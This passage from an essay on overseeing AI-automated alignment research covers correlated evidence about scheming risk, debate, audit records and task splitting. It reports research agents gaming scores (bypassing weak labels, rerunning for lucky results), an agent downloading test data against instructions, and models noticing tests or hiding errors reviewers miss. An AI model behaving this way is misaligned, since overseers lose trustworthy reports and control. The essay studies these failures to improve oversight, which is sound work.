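in favour of safety. The risk of scheming is 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1 per cent. But if the ten papers rest so completely on one assumption that they amount to a single paper, the odds are only 2 to 1, and the risk is about 33 per cent. The same ten papers could therefore support either figure, and a reviewer who found no fault in any of them would not know which was right.

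Real cases will usually fall in between. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the shared theory is right, in which case the papers are independent. If it is wrong, the experiments would have given the same reassuring results whether or not the model was scheming. The last column of the table shows the risk in that case.

| Number of favourable papers | Risk if the papers are independent | Risk if they count as one paper | Risk with a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong |
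|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 33% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 33% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 33% | 9.1% |

Increasing the number of papers from ten to twenty makes a careless reader about a thousand times more confident but hardly changes the risk in the last column, which cannot fall below about 9 per cent however many papers the agents write. Reducing that risk further would require testing the theory itself or finding evidence that doesn't depend on it.

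Some connections between papers are easy to spot, such as when two use the same technique to examine a model's internal workings. Others are much less obvious, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on one another even if no two of them do. For example, if someone tosses two coins and writes on a card whether they match, seeing one coin doesn't help anyone guess what the card says, but seeing both reveals it. A reviewer who compared papers only in pairs could miss such a connection. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would fail at once.

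People could reduce the problem by relying on fewer papers, perhaps letting an agent select the most important ones. But then they would have to trust the agent's selection, like the biologist who sees five hypotheses out of 300. Bowkis and colleagues think methods from forecasting and safety engineering may help, including diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These diagrams can show only the connections that somebody has thought of.

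### Would reviewers miss more errors than they do now?

Human research contains both kinds of error too. Ten papers by human researchers can share a false assumption, and so can a whole field, as when physicists assumed that light travelled through an aether. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automation would make things worse, and they give five reasons why errors in AI-generated research may be harder to spot.

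The most convincing reason to doubt that checking outputs is enough is that training an AI on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Human researchers want approval too, but reviews don't directly adjust their brains the way training adjusts a model's weights.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that tests a model for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which lets the model see that it is being tested. A reviewer who noticed the name could fix it in seconds. But models can recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so the wording of a test might also reveal that it is a test, and few reviewers would check for that.

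Two more reasons concern how AI systems would carry out the research. Copies of one model have the same training and weights (the numbers that determine how the model responds), so their mistakes are likely to be more similar than those of people from different laboratories. Agents can also produce far more papers than people can, so an assessment may rest on more evidence, with more hidden connections, while reviewers have less time for each paper. Both problems depend partly on how people organise the work, since a company could use several different models or limit how much they write.

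Finally, aligning systems far more capable than people may require arguments that people can't follow at all. This is the most speculative of the five reasons, but careful reviewing would help with it the least.

Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often reviewers miss AI errors compared with human ones, so the size of the difference is unknown. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the two AI-written papers had obvious faults that the expert graders found, which is mildly reassuring about the systems of 2026. But those experts had already spent months on the same questions, and there may be nobody who knows the right answer to a safety question.

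### Checking the work and checking who did it

In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. For example, someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can learn enough physics to judge its contents, or can find out who wrote it and how. Most people combine the two, and rely more on evaluating the process when they are less able to judge the contents.

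This explains why a colleague's paper may be easier to review than an identical one from an AI system. The reviewer usually has good reason to believe that the colleague was trying to do good research, not just to produce something that looked good. Carlsmith notes that evidence of this intent may be harder to get for AI systems, so their outputs need closer checking. The argument that it doesn't matter where the work came from, which works well for a proof, is therefore much weaker here.

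For an AI system, Carlsmith treats evaluating the process as a question about generalisation. People can see how the system behaves on work they can check, and want to predict how it will behave on work they can't. They can study its behaviour under many conditions and examine its internal workings. Both kinds of evidence themselves come from alignment research, so people will need some research they can check directly before they can rely on much research they can't.

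Carlsmith thinks people can oversee some alignment research by checking its outputs, because some kinds are easier to evaluate than others. In the easiest kind, people only have to check whether a number, such as a model's score on an honesty test, has gone up. Ordinary experimental research is less clear-cut, because reviewers have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. But a wrong interpretation usually makes predictions that later experiments can refute. People have a fairly good record of evaluating physics and biology this way, and Carlsmith expects experimental alignment research to be about as hard to evaluate.

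He is less hopeful about conceptual research, where people can't use experiments or formal proof to settle a question before they have to act on the answer. They can only think and argue about it, as in philosophy or predictions about the distant future, and their disagreements tend to last. This category depends on how people can test an idea, not on how abstract it is. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but astronomers and physicists could test its predictions. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it isn't clear whose judgement an AI should learn to match.

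Carlsmith is more optimistic than the Institute, but he also accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many different results into an accurate estimate of risk. The ten papers can lead to an estimate of either 0.1 per cent or 33 per cent, depending on how they are combined. People might evaluate each experiment as well as they evaluate biology and still combine the results wrongly. Carlsmith replies that large amounts of automated experimental research could improve the methods people use to check conceptual work. That seems plausible, but testing those methods requires questions with known answers, and conceptual research has few of them.

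The two also set slightly different goals. Carlsmith asks whether people can safely build AI systems that match the best human alignment researchers, which he expects to take less conceptual work than aligning far more capable systems. Bowkis and colleagues consider many generations of AI systems, each helping to assess the next. An error that people could survive in the first generation might matter much more in the fifth.

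### Leike's case for evaluation

Jan Leike has long defended checking. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) described the strategy he was then pursuing at OpenAI. People would build an AI system that could make more progress on alignment than they could, then evaluate its work rather than solve the whole problem themselves. He expected this to save effort because he thought evaluating work was easier than producing it in most fields.

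Leike's best evidence about research comes from a test in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers. He estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. The committees still agreed on 77 per cent of decisions.

The committees agreed on 77 per cent of papers, but much of that agreement could be chance, because each committee rejected most papers. They disagreed on the other 23 per cent, and each would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, so each must have accepted about 23 per cent. Two committees that accepted that share at random would agree about 65 per cent of the time (0.23² + 0.77²). The real committees were about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This supports Leike's claim that a short review contains real information about a long piece of work. But it doesn't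 show that the reviewers were right, because reviewers with the same bias would also agree.

Another of Leike's examples compares products that are easy and hard to evaluate. Most people can compare two smartphones without being able to build one, so bad smartphones don't sell well. But buyers of dietary supplements can't test them in a laboratory, so many low-quality supplements are sold. A safety assessment for a very capable model could be more like a supplement, because the people who have to approve it can't directly test the property they care about.

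Leike also argued that people who doubt they can evaluate AI-generated alignment research should be just as worried about human research. If alignment research is no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the alignment problem couldn't convince anybody else, and every developer would have to solve it separately. Leike (2023) made the same point in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers.

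This is a good reason not to hold AI research to a standard that human research has never met. But it doesn't show that people can evaluate either kind well, or both equally well. A reviewer of human research has evidence about the author's intentions, as Carlsmith points out, and if Bowkis and colleagues are right, the remaining errors are easier to find. It is therefore consistent to trust peer review for papers by people and distrust it for papers by a model trained to please reviewers.

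Leike has acknowledged much of this. In the 2023 talk, he said that AI systems would have an incentive to produce proposals that looked good but had hidden flaws, and that a core difficulty was knowing which proposals people could really evaluate. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he wrote that choosing better problems to work on could greatly speed up alignment research. But he, too, distinguished steering the research from doing it, saying he would be least willing to entrust those choices to models whose alignment was in doubt.

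In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike was more optimistic than ever, though he reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks after his team had worked on them for much of 2025. He gave several reasons why this might not matter. Researchers have found ways to measure progress in many areas of alignment. They will be able to understand the work of an AI researcher at their own level, because it is in their own field. And models with poor judgement about what to try can still try many things, and people can keep the interesting results and ask the models to replicate them many times.

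A commenter on the post objected that people can't pick out the fuzzy judgements and check only those, because they occur throughout the research, down to which results an agent decides to plot. The commenter also argued that science corrects itself largely because different groups make different mistakes, whereas a few closely related models would tend to make the same ones. This second objection is strongest against the proposal to replicate results. Repeating an experiment will expose a lucky result, but if every repetition relies on the same false assumption, the repetitions add no more than the extra ten papers in the table. Leike's point about readability is harder to dismiss for systems at about the human level, though he agrees that it will stop applying once people no longer understand what models are doing.

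### When the research has a score

Leike's claim about measurable research has since done well in experiments. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study from April 2026 on which Leike also worked, gave AI agents a problem that resembles the supervision of systems smarter than people. A weak model labels examples, sometimes wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels. The score is the share of the performance gap that a training method recovers:

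(result of the method − result of the weak model) / (best possible result − result of the weak model)

The best possible result is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct labels. If the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time and the best possible result is 80 per cent, a method that reaches 75 per cent scores 0.75. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

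Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with them, as Leike predicted. But the agents also raised the score without solving the problem, in ways none of the researchers had foreseen. On math questions, for example, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it didn't need the weak model's labels. The researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the results. They had known exactly what they wanted to measure and had worked hard to make the tests resistant to cheating.

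The winning method also worked less well elsewhere, scoring 0.94 on new mathematical tasks but 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, they found no significant improvement. Anthropic suggests that the limits of this early trial may explain this. Even so, the 0.97 was genuine, but anyone who took it as evidence about large models would have been misled. In this case, people could find that out by trying the method, because a failure would not have done serious harm.

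*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended this approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain small models to behave better on several public tests at once. The agents' score was a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve results on even one test scored zero. For example, a method that closed 80 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on two tests and none of it on a third would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53 per cent.

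Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas. They proposed ideas for seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of about six hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But for all ten problems, the agents' methods also improved behaviour on tests the agents had never seen. This is strong evidence that AI systems can do useful alignment research when people have a good way to score it.

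Chen and colleagues also gave some agents a human idea to start from, and those agents did no better than the ones that chose their own direction. They suggest that such agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That may be true of choosing a method, but people had already chosen the ten problems and the tests for each, and those choices were more important. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to work towards when a problem is new or rare and nobody has built a test for it. Citing Bowkis and colleagues, they also warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

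One of the experiments came close to the plan of having each generation of models help align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72 per cent for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The audit covered only those ten problems, so the two versions might differ more in other ways.

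Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts in the main study, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these cases, an agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score, and none of the methods they reported came from such an attempt. But Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code before each run, and also decided whether each suspicious case was cheating. If it tended to overlook some kinds of cheating in its own work, the 2.4 per cent would not include them.

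## What can overseers add to checking, and does it work?

People had more influence over the study by Chen and colleagues by choosing the problems and tests than they would have had by approving its results. Most projects offer several chances to make such choices, because each set of results leads to a decision about what to try next.

### Choosing what to test next

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can leave this choice to a scientist. The system does research that needs only data and a computer, and it tests one hypothesis per round. Within a round, a director agent asks other agents to write code, analyse data or search the literature, and uses each reply to decide what to ask for next. The system then adds the findings, including failures, to a running report. Before the next round, another agent reads the report and suggests hypotheses. The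 scientist can choose one, edit it, ask for more or write their own.

The overseer in the setter model had no right to edit or replace a proposal. That right is worth less to a scientist who always picks from the suggestions, and using it takes expert time in every round.

Queen and colleagues compared a run steered by a scientist with an autonomous one at predicting how mutations change a protein's function. They used 217 sets of laboratory measurements and scored each run by how well it ranked the mutations, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one unrelated to the measurements. The steered run had a median score of 0.551, against 0.531 for the autonomous run, and did better on 134 of the 217 sets. The scientist had changed the whole approach. The autonomous run combined scores from existing models, while the steered one trained a new model on the measured effects of mutations.

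This is weak evidence for steering. It compares only two runs, and Queen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't credit the gain to the scientist alone because the AI models and research budgets also differed. The task also had a score, so the comparison can't show whether people choose better questions when there is no score, which is where steering should matter most.

Their three case studies come closer to that situation, but have no autonomous runs for comparison. An economist studying home insurance in Florida wanted a description of the market and had to keep correcting the system when it started making claims about causes. A computational biologist found that the first hypotheses often needed a lot of editing before they addressed a biologically meaningful question. But the system proposed the idea behind the biologist's main finding. The finding was that, in one type of immune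 cell, genes that regulate many other genes and are regulated by many others are unusually often linked to autoimmune disease. So people can steer a project well without having all the ideas.

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue more generally for keeping people involved. They think AI systems are useful in the natural sciences as collaborators, with people keeping at least one of four tasks: specifying the problem, operating the instruments, carrying out the experiments or interpreting the results. Their main example is the search for solid materials that conduct ions in batteries. An AI system can look for a material that conducts well or one that is easy to manufacture, but somebody has to decide whether conductivity or manufacturing is holding batteries back.

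The four tasks give people very different amounts of control. A technician who runs the instruments for a system that chose the problem would meet the condition but have no say in the agenda. Specifying the problem gives people the most say in it, but even this can become a formality. Bisht and colleagues warn that people with a powerful tool tend to look for problems that suit it, usually ones with plenty of data and something easy to measure.

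### Keeping a record

People can steer well only if they know what happened in earlier rounds. With a good record, a checker can also see how many ideas the system tried, which a finished result can't show.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, built a tool that makes an agent keep its record as a tree of hypotheses. Suppose the agent's first hypothesis is that a certain protein drives liver scarring. The tree lists each experiment as supporting the hypothesis, conflicting with it or having no bearing on it. If the fourth experiment conflicts with it, the agent may add a branch for a revised hypothesis, such as that the protein drives scarring only when oxygen is low. The link between the two hypotheses shows that the revised one explains the fourth experiment but, say, no longer explains the second. The agent also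 gives each hypothesis a probability, and the tool flags unresolved conflicts to investigate next. The agent has to review the whole tree before it submits a final answer.

Yu and colleagues tested this in simulated worlds with hidden scientific laws. In one set of tests, the share of runs with claims that the agent's own data didn't support fell from 25.1 to 19.8 per cent. The share of runs in which the agent noticed conflicting evidence but kept its belief fell from 15.7 to 9.5 per cent. Failures to explore widely enough fell only from 16.9 to 14.8 per cent, so the record did more to help agents use their evidence than to help them think of new possibilities.

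The tree doesn't prove that its contents are right or complete. The same AI model proposes the hypotheses, assigns their probabilities and chooses which ones to keep. At each step it generates four candidates and adds only one to the tree. The probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent across the hypotheses already in the tree. A hypothesis at 70 per cent is therefore rated above the others in the tree, but the figure doesn't account for the chance that the true explanation isn't there. This is the bad lot problem again, and a reader could easily miss it.

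A log that software makes automatically is better evidence of what an agent did than the agent's own account. DiscoveryAgent saves every action and every version of the code. Scientists can ask a separate audit agent to search these records, trace a claim to its source or repeat an analysis. To test the audit agents, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a finished project and made 25 of them false. Their score combined the share of false claims that an auditor flagged with the share of flagged claims that were false, where 1 is perfect. The best auditor scored 0.965 with the records and 0.268 without them.

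They then gave eight people a paper containing deliberate errors and an hour to review it. The four who had an audit agent and the full records found an average of 3.5 errors each. The four who had only the paper and the code found one in total. The difference is large, but the groups were tiny, and the study can't show how much of it came from the records and how much from the AI help. In both tests, the correct information was in the records. It is much easier for an auditor to find that a paper misreports an experiment than to find that the experiment was a bad idea.

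Audits also found mistakes that nobody had planted. In one round of the autonomous run on proteins, the system had downloaded test data against its instructions. The researchers restored a state saved before that round, tightened the restrictions and reran the work. In the gene project, the system had sorted genes into families by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes beginning with "CD" as related. This error undermined the conclusion of an early round.

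Bisht and colleagues would go further and require AI systems to register each hypothesis publicly before testing it, as researchers already do for clinical trials. Software could do this automatically with little effort. A reader who saw that one success came from 20 registered tests could then correct for the number of tests. But the register would show only hypotheses that were about to be tested, so the 295 that the biologist never saw would still be missing unless the system had to register those too.

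### What oversight took in one laboratory

In *The Oversight Fallacy* (Data & Society, July 2026), Passi and Singh report on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where a team was testing whether AI agents could do ordinary laboratory tasks in a way that scientists would accept. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those results. Its final numbers fell within the accepted range, so it would have passed a check of its output.

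The researchers checked the agent's work and found that it had used one fly to stand in for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Suppose five flies speed up by 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 millimetres a second when the light comes on. The average is 5, which is also the third fly's result. Using almost any other fly would give a wrong answer, and even the right answer would not show how much the flies differ.

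The team found this by auditing the work after the agent had finished. Passi and Singh also describe monitoring, in which people watch for problems while an agent works, and steering, in which they set its instructions and limits beforehand. They argue that all three depend on four conditions:

- **Knowledge:** people understand what the system can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** they can see and interpret what it is doing.
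- **Control:** they can restrict or direct its work.
- **Intervention:** they can step in before a small error becomes a serious one.

Developers often provide a pause button or an approval prompt, which helps with the last condition. But people can't use a pause button well unless they can tell when something has gone wrong, and a complete log doesn't guarantee that they can. In one case that Passi and Singh cite, five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Anyone checking their work would have had to read 7,230 words.

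The laboratory's lead researcher monitored a task about walking flies in a more practical way, by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions. If they didn't, something earlier in the analysis was wrong. But the plot could still look right if every label was off by one frame. An agent could cause this error by moving data between programming languages, because some number the first video frame 0 and others number it 1. The researcher described this as a risk, and knew to look for it because he knew the method well.

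Steering the agent was difficult with both brief and detailed instructions. With brief instructions, the agent had to make more decisions itself and could misunderstand the task. With detailed ones, the researchers did so much of the thinking that they weren't sure what the agent's success would show. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with brief instructions, but detailed ones cost more to run. These observations show how failures get past a check of the output, but they don't measure how often this happens, because they come from one team that was looking for failures.

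### Asking for rival proposals

Even when a system's actions are recorded, it can still control which options people see. A second generator can weaken that control. In the setter model, the overseer wanted 0, the fallback was −4, and a proposer who wanted +10 could get almost +4. Suppose a second proposer wants −10. If the first offers +3.9, the second can win with −3, which is closer to 0. The first can then win with +2, and so on until one of them offers 0. But if the second proposer also wants +10, it has no reason to undercut the first, and the overseer still ends up near +4.

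Rival systems can help even if they have no aims of their own, because their lists may contain different ideas. Suppose each system's top five hypotheses include the true cause of scarring 40 per cent of the time. At least one of two independent lists would include it 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), but a second list identical to the first would leave the figure at 40 per cent. Reading the second list would take the biologist the same effort in either case.

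Bisht and colleagues tested how much the lists might differ. They gave 12 AI models from four companies about 100 papers in materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each paper. They used software to score how similar the hypotheses were in meaning. For the materials papers, the average similarity was 0.72 between hypotheses from the same model and 0.64 between hypotheses from different companies' models. By another measure, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten hypotheses from ten models amounted to 3.6. For the biology papers, the counts were 2.6 and 3.1.

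Using ten models instead of one produced only about a fifth to a quarter more variety. Bisht and colleagues suggest several reasons. The models learn from much the same published research, and developers train them towards answers that human raters find familiar. A model trained on another model's output can also pick up its habits. But some similarity was inevitable because every hypothesis had to extend a given paper. The study by Bao and colleagues also suggests that people might not have produced much more variety.

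A laboratory can't assume that two AI systems are independent just because different companies built them. It could give the systems different data or starting assumptions, or ask people from another field for ideas. Keeping some human-led projects going would also give it more to fall back on if the systems fail.

### Letting AI systems argue

The rivals can criticise each other's proposals as well as offering their own. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person, or a weaker AI system, decides which is right. Suppose a system defends a hypothesis about scarring with an argument of 30 steps. The biologist may not have time to check every step, but if an opponent finds an error in the 17th and points it out, the biologist has to check only that one. The method relies on the opponent finding the flaw and the judge recognising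 it.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people across five experiments. They designed the study so that about half the participants would start with a mistaken view of a technical subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about the subject, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or heard from only one, and then chose again.

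| Who judged, and how | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41% | 58% | yes |
| People, after hearing one side | 51% | 49% | no |
| People, after a debate, answering a related question | 51% | 58% | no |
| Groups of people, after a debate, with a weighted vote | 46% | 65% | yes |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 85% | 90% | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85% | 79% | no |

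Hearing both sides helped people but hearing only one didn't, which is good evidence for having a rival argue the other side. But individual judges were still wrong about two times in five, compared with half the time if they had guessed. The group that read debates also started from a lower level, and its final score was about 9 points higher than that of the group that heard one side. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that result could easily be due to chance.

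Results with AI judges help explain why debate works only in some cases. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved programming problems and logic puzzles, another criticised its answers, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Accepting wrong answers is the kind of error that matters most when a system produces many bad ideas.

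Elasky and colleagues also found that almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a laboratory could save money by skipping the rebuttals. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which the advisers, instead of arguing as opponents, work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can check. The method improved judges' accuracy by an average of 12.9 per cent.

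Carro and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues both used questions with known answers in their experiments. People could also have two systems debate whether the hypothesis ranked fortieth deserved a test more than the one ranked fifth, but these results provide little evidence about whether that would lead to better choices.

### Splitting the task into parts

If a judgement is too hard to check as a whole, people can try to divide it into smaller ones. An AI system might split a safety assessment into questions about each experiment, people would answer those, and their answers would determine the verdict. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute have two objections to relying on this method or on debate for such assessments.

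Some parts of a split task will still need difficult judgement, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. A wrong answer would affect every assessment that cites the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting the task is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

Their second objection is that splitting the task doesn't solve the problem of the ten papers that share an assumption. Debate was designed for arguments like mathematical proofs, where the conclusion is true if every step is valid. In a safety assessment, each part gives only a probability, and people can judge every part correctly without learning how the parts are connected.

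Somebody also has to decide how to split the task. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) points out that rewarding an agent for completing subtasks doesn't show whether they were the right subtasks to create. An AI system that divides up a research problem is therefore deciding part of what gets researched, and whoever checks the parts may never ask what it left out. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) adds that subtasks can lose the context that gave them meaning, and that which tasks can usefully be split is still unclear.

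Overseers can also divide the work by expertise. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes using specialists who can't identify the right answer but can rule out wrong ones in their own fields. For large bodies of research, Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking an agent for a few new studies that capture what the whole collection found. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, and its success would show how much information the studies had kept. People would have less to read and fewer connections to work out. Their proposal is still an idea for future research.

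### What this costs in speed

All of these additions take time, and they slow a project proportionally more as AI systems get faster. Suppose a project has 16 rounds, as the astronomy project with DiscoveryAgent did, and that the agents need a day for each round and the scientist half a day to review it. The project takes 24 days instead of 16. If the agents become ten times faster, it takes 9.6 days with the reviews and 1.6 without. The reviews then take up more than four fifths of the time, which puts the laboratory at a disadvantage against competitors that skip them.

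Anthropic already describes researchers' time as the bottleneck in fixing alignment failures. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the term "span of control" from management studies, where it means the number of workers one manager can supervise. They argue that organisations need to find out how many agents an expert can oversee without becoming exhausted or making too many mistakes. The number will depend on the work, because a computer can check a formal proof, but open-ended research needs either a very trustworthy agent or a lot of expensive human attention.

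Passi and Singh argue that some of this delay is worth having, and the difficulty is deciding where to put it. They also warn against making people responsible for oversight without giving them the time and authority to do it. The astronomer working with DiscoveryAgent found it less tiring to step in between rounds than to approve every action. Tomašev and colleagues suggest stricter limits for irreversible actions. In the liver-scarring laboratory, that would mean letting the agents run cheap computer analyses freely and slowing down only when someone is about to commit three years to a drug target.

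### Are people better at setting the agenda?

Giving people more control over the agenda also gives their biases more influence. The scientists Bao and colleagues surveyed preferred ideas close to their earlier work, and cardiologists spent years measuring heartbeats when they needed to know about deaths. Bisht and colleagues reply that an AI system should be compared with science as a whole, in which replication, peer review and criticism from rivals correct many individual mistakes. Since AI models tend to give similar answers, consulting more of them is unlikely to have the same effect.

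This is a good reason to keep many different people involved in choosing research. It is a weaker reason to have a single scientist steer a fast AI system, because the system will pursue that scientist's bad hunches as efficiently as the good ones. In the DiscoveryAgent projects, the economist kept the system from drifting into causal claims, but the astronomer reported that the system's results had challenged some assumptions about what images and brightness measurements reveal about a galaxy.

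People therefore don't have to be better judges than AI systems for their choices to be useful, as long as they make different mistakes. They are less likely to do so if they read the system's suggestions before thinking of their own. The biologist could spend an afternoon writing down five hypotheses about scarring before opening the system's list.
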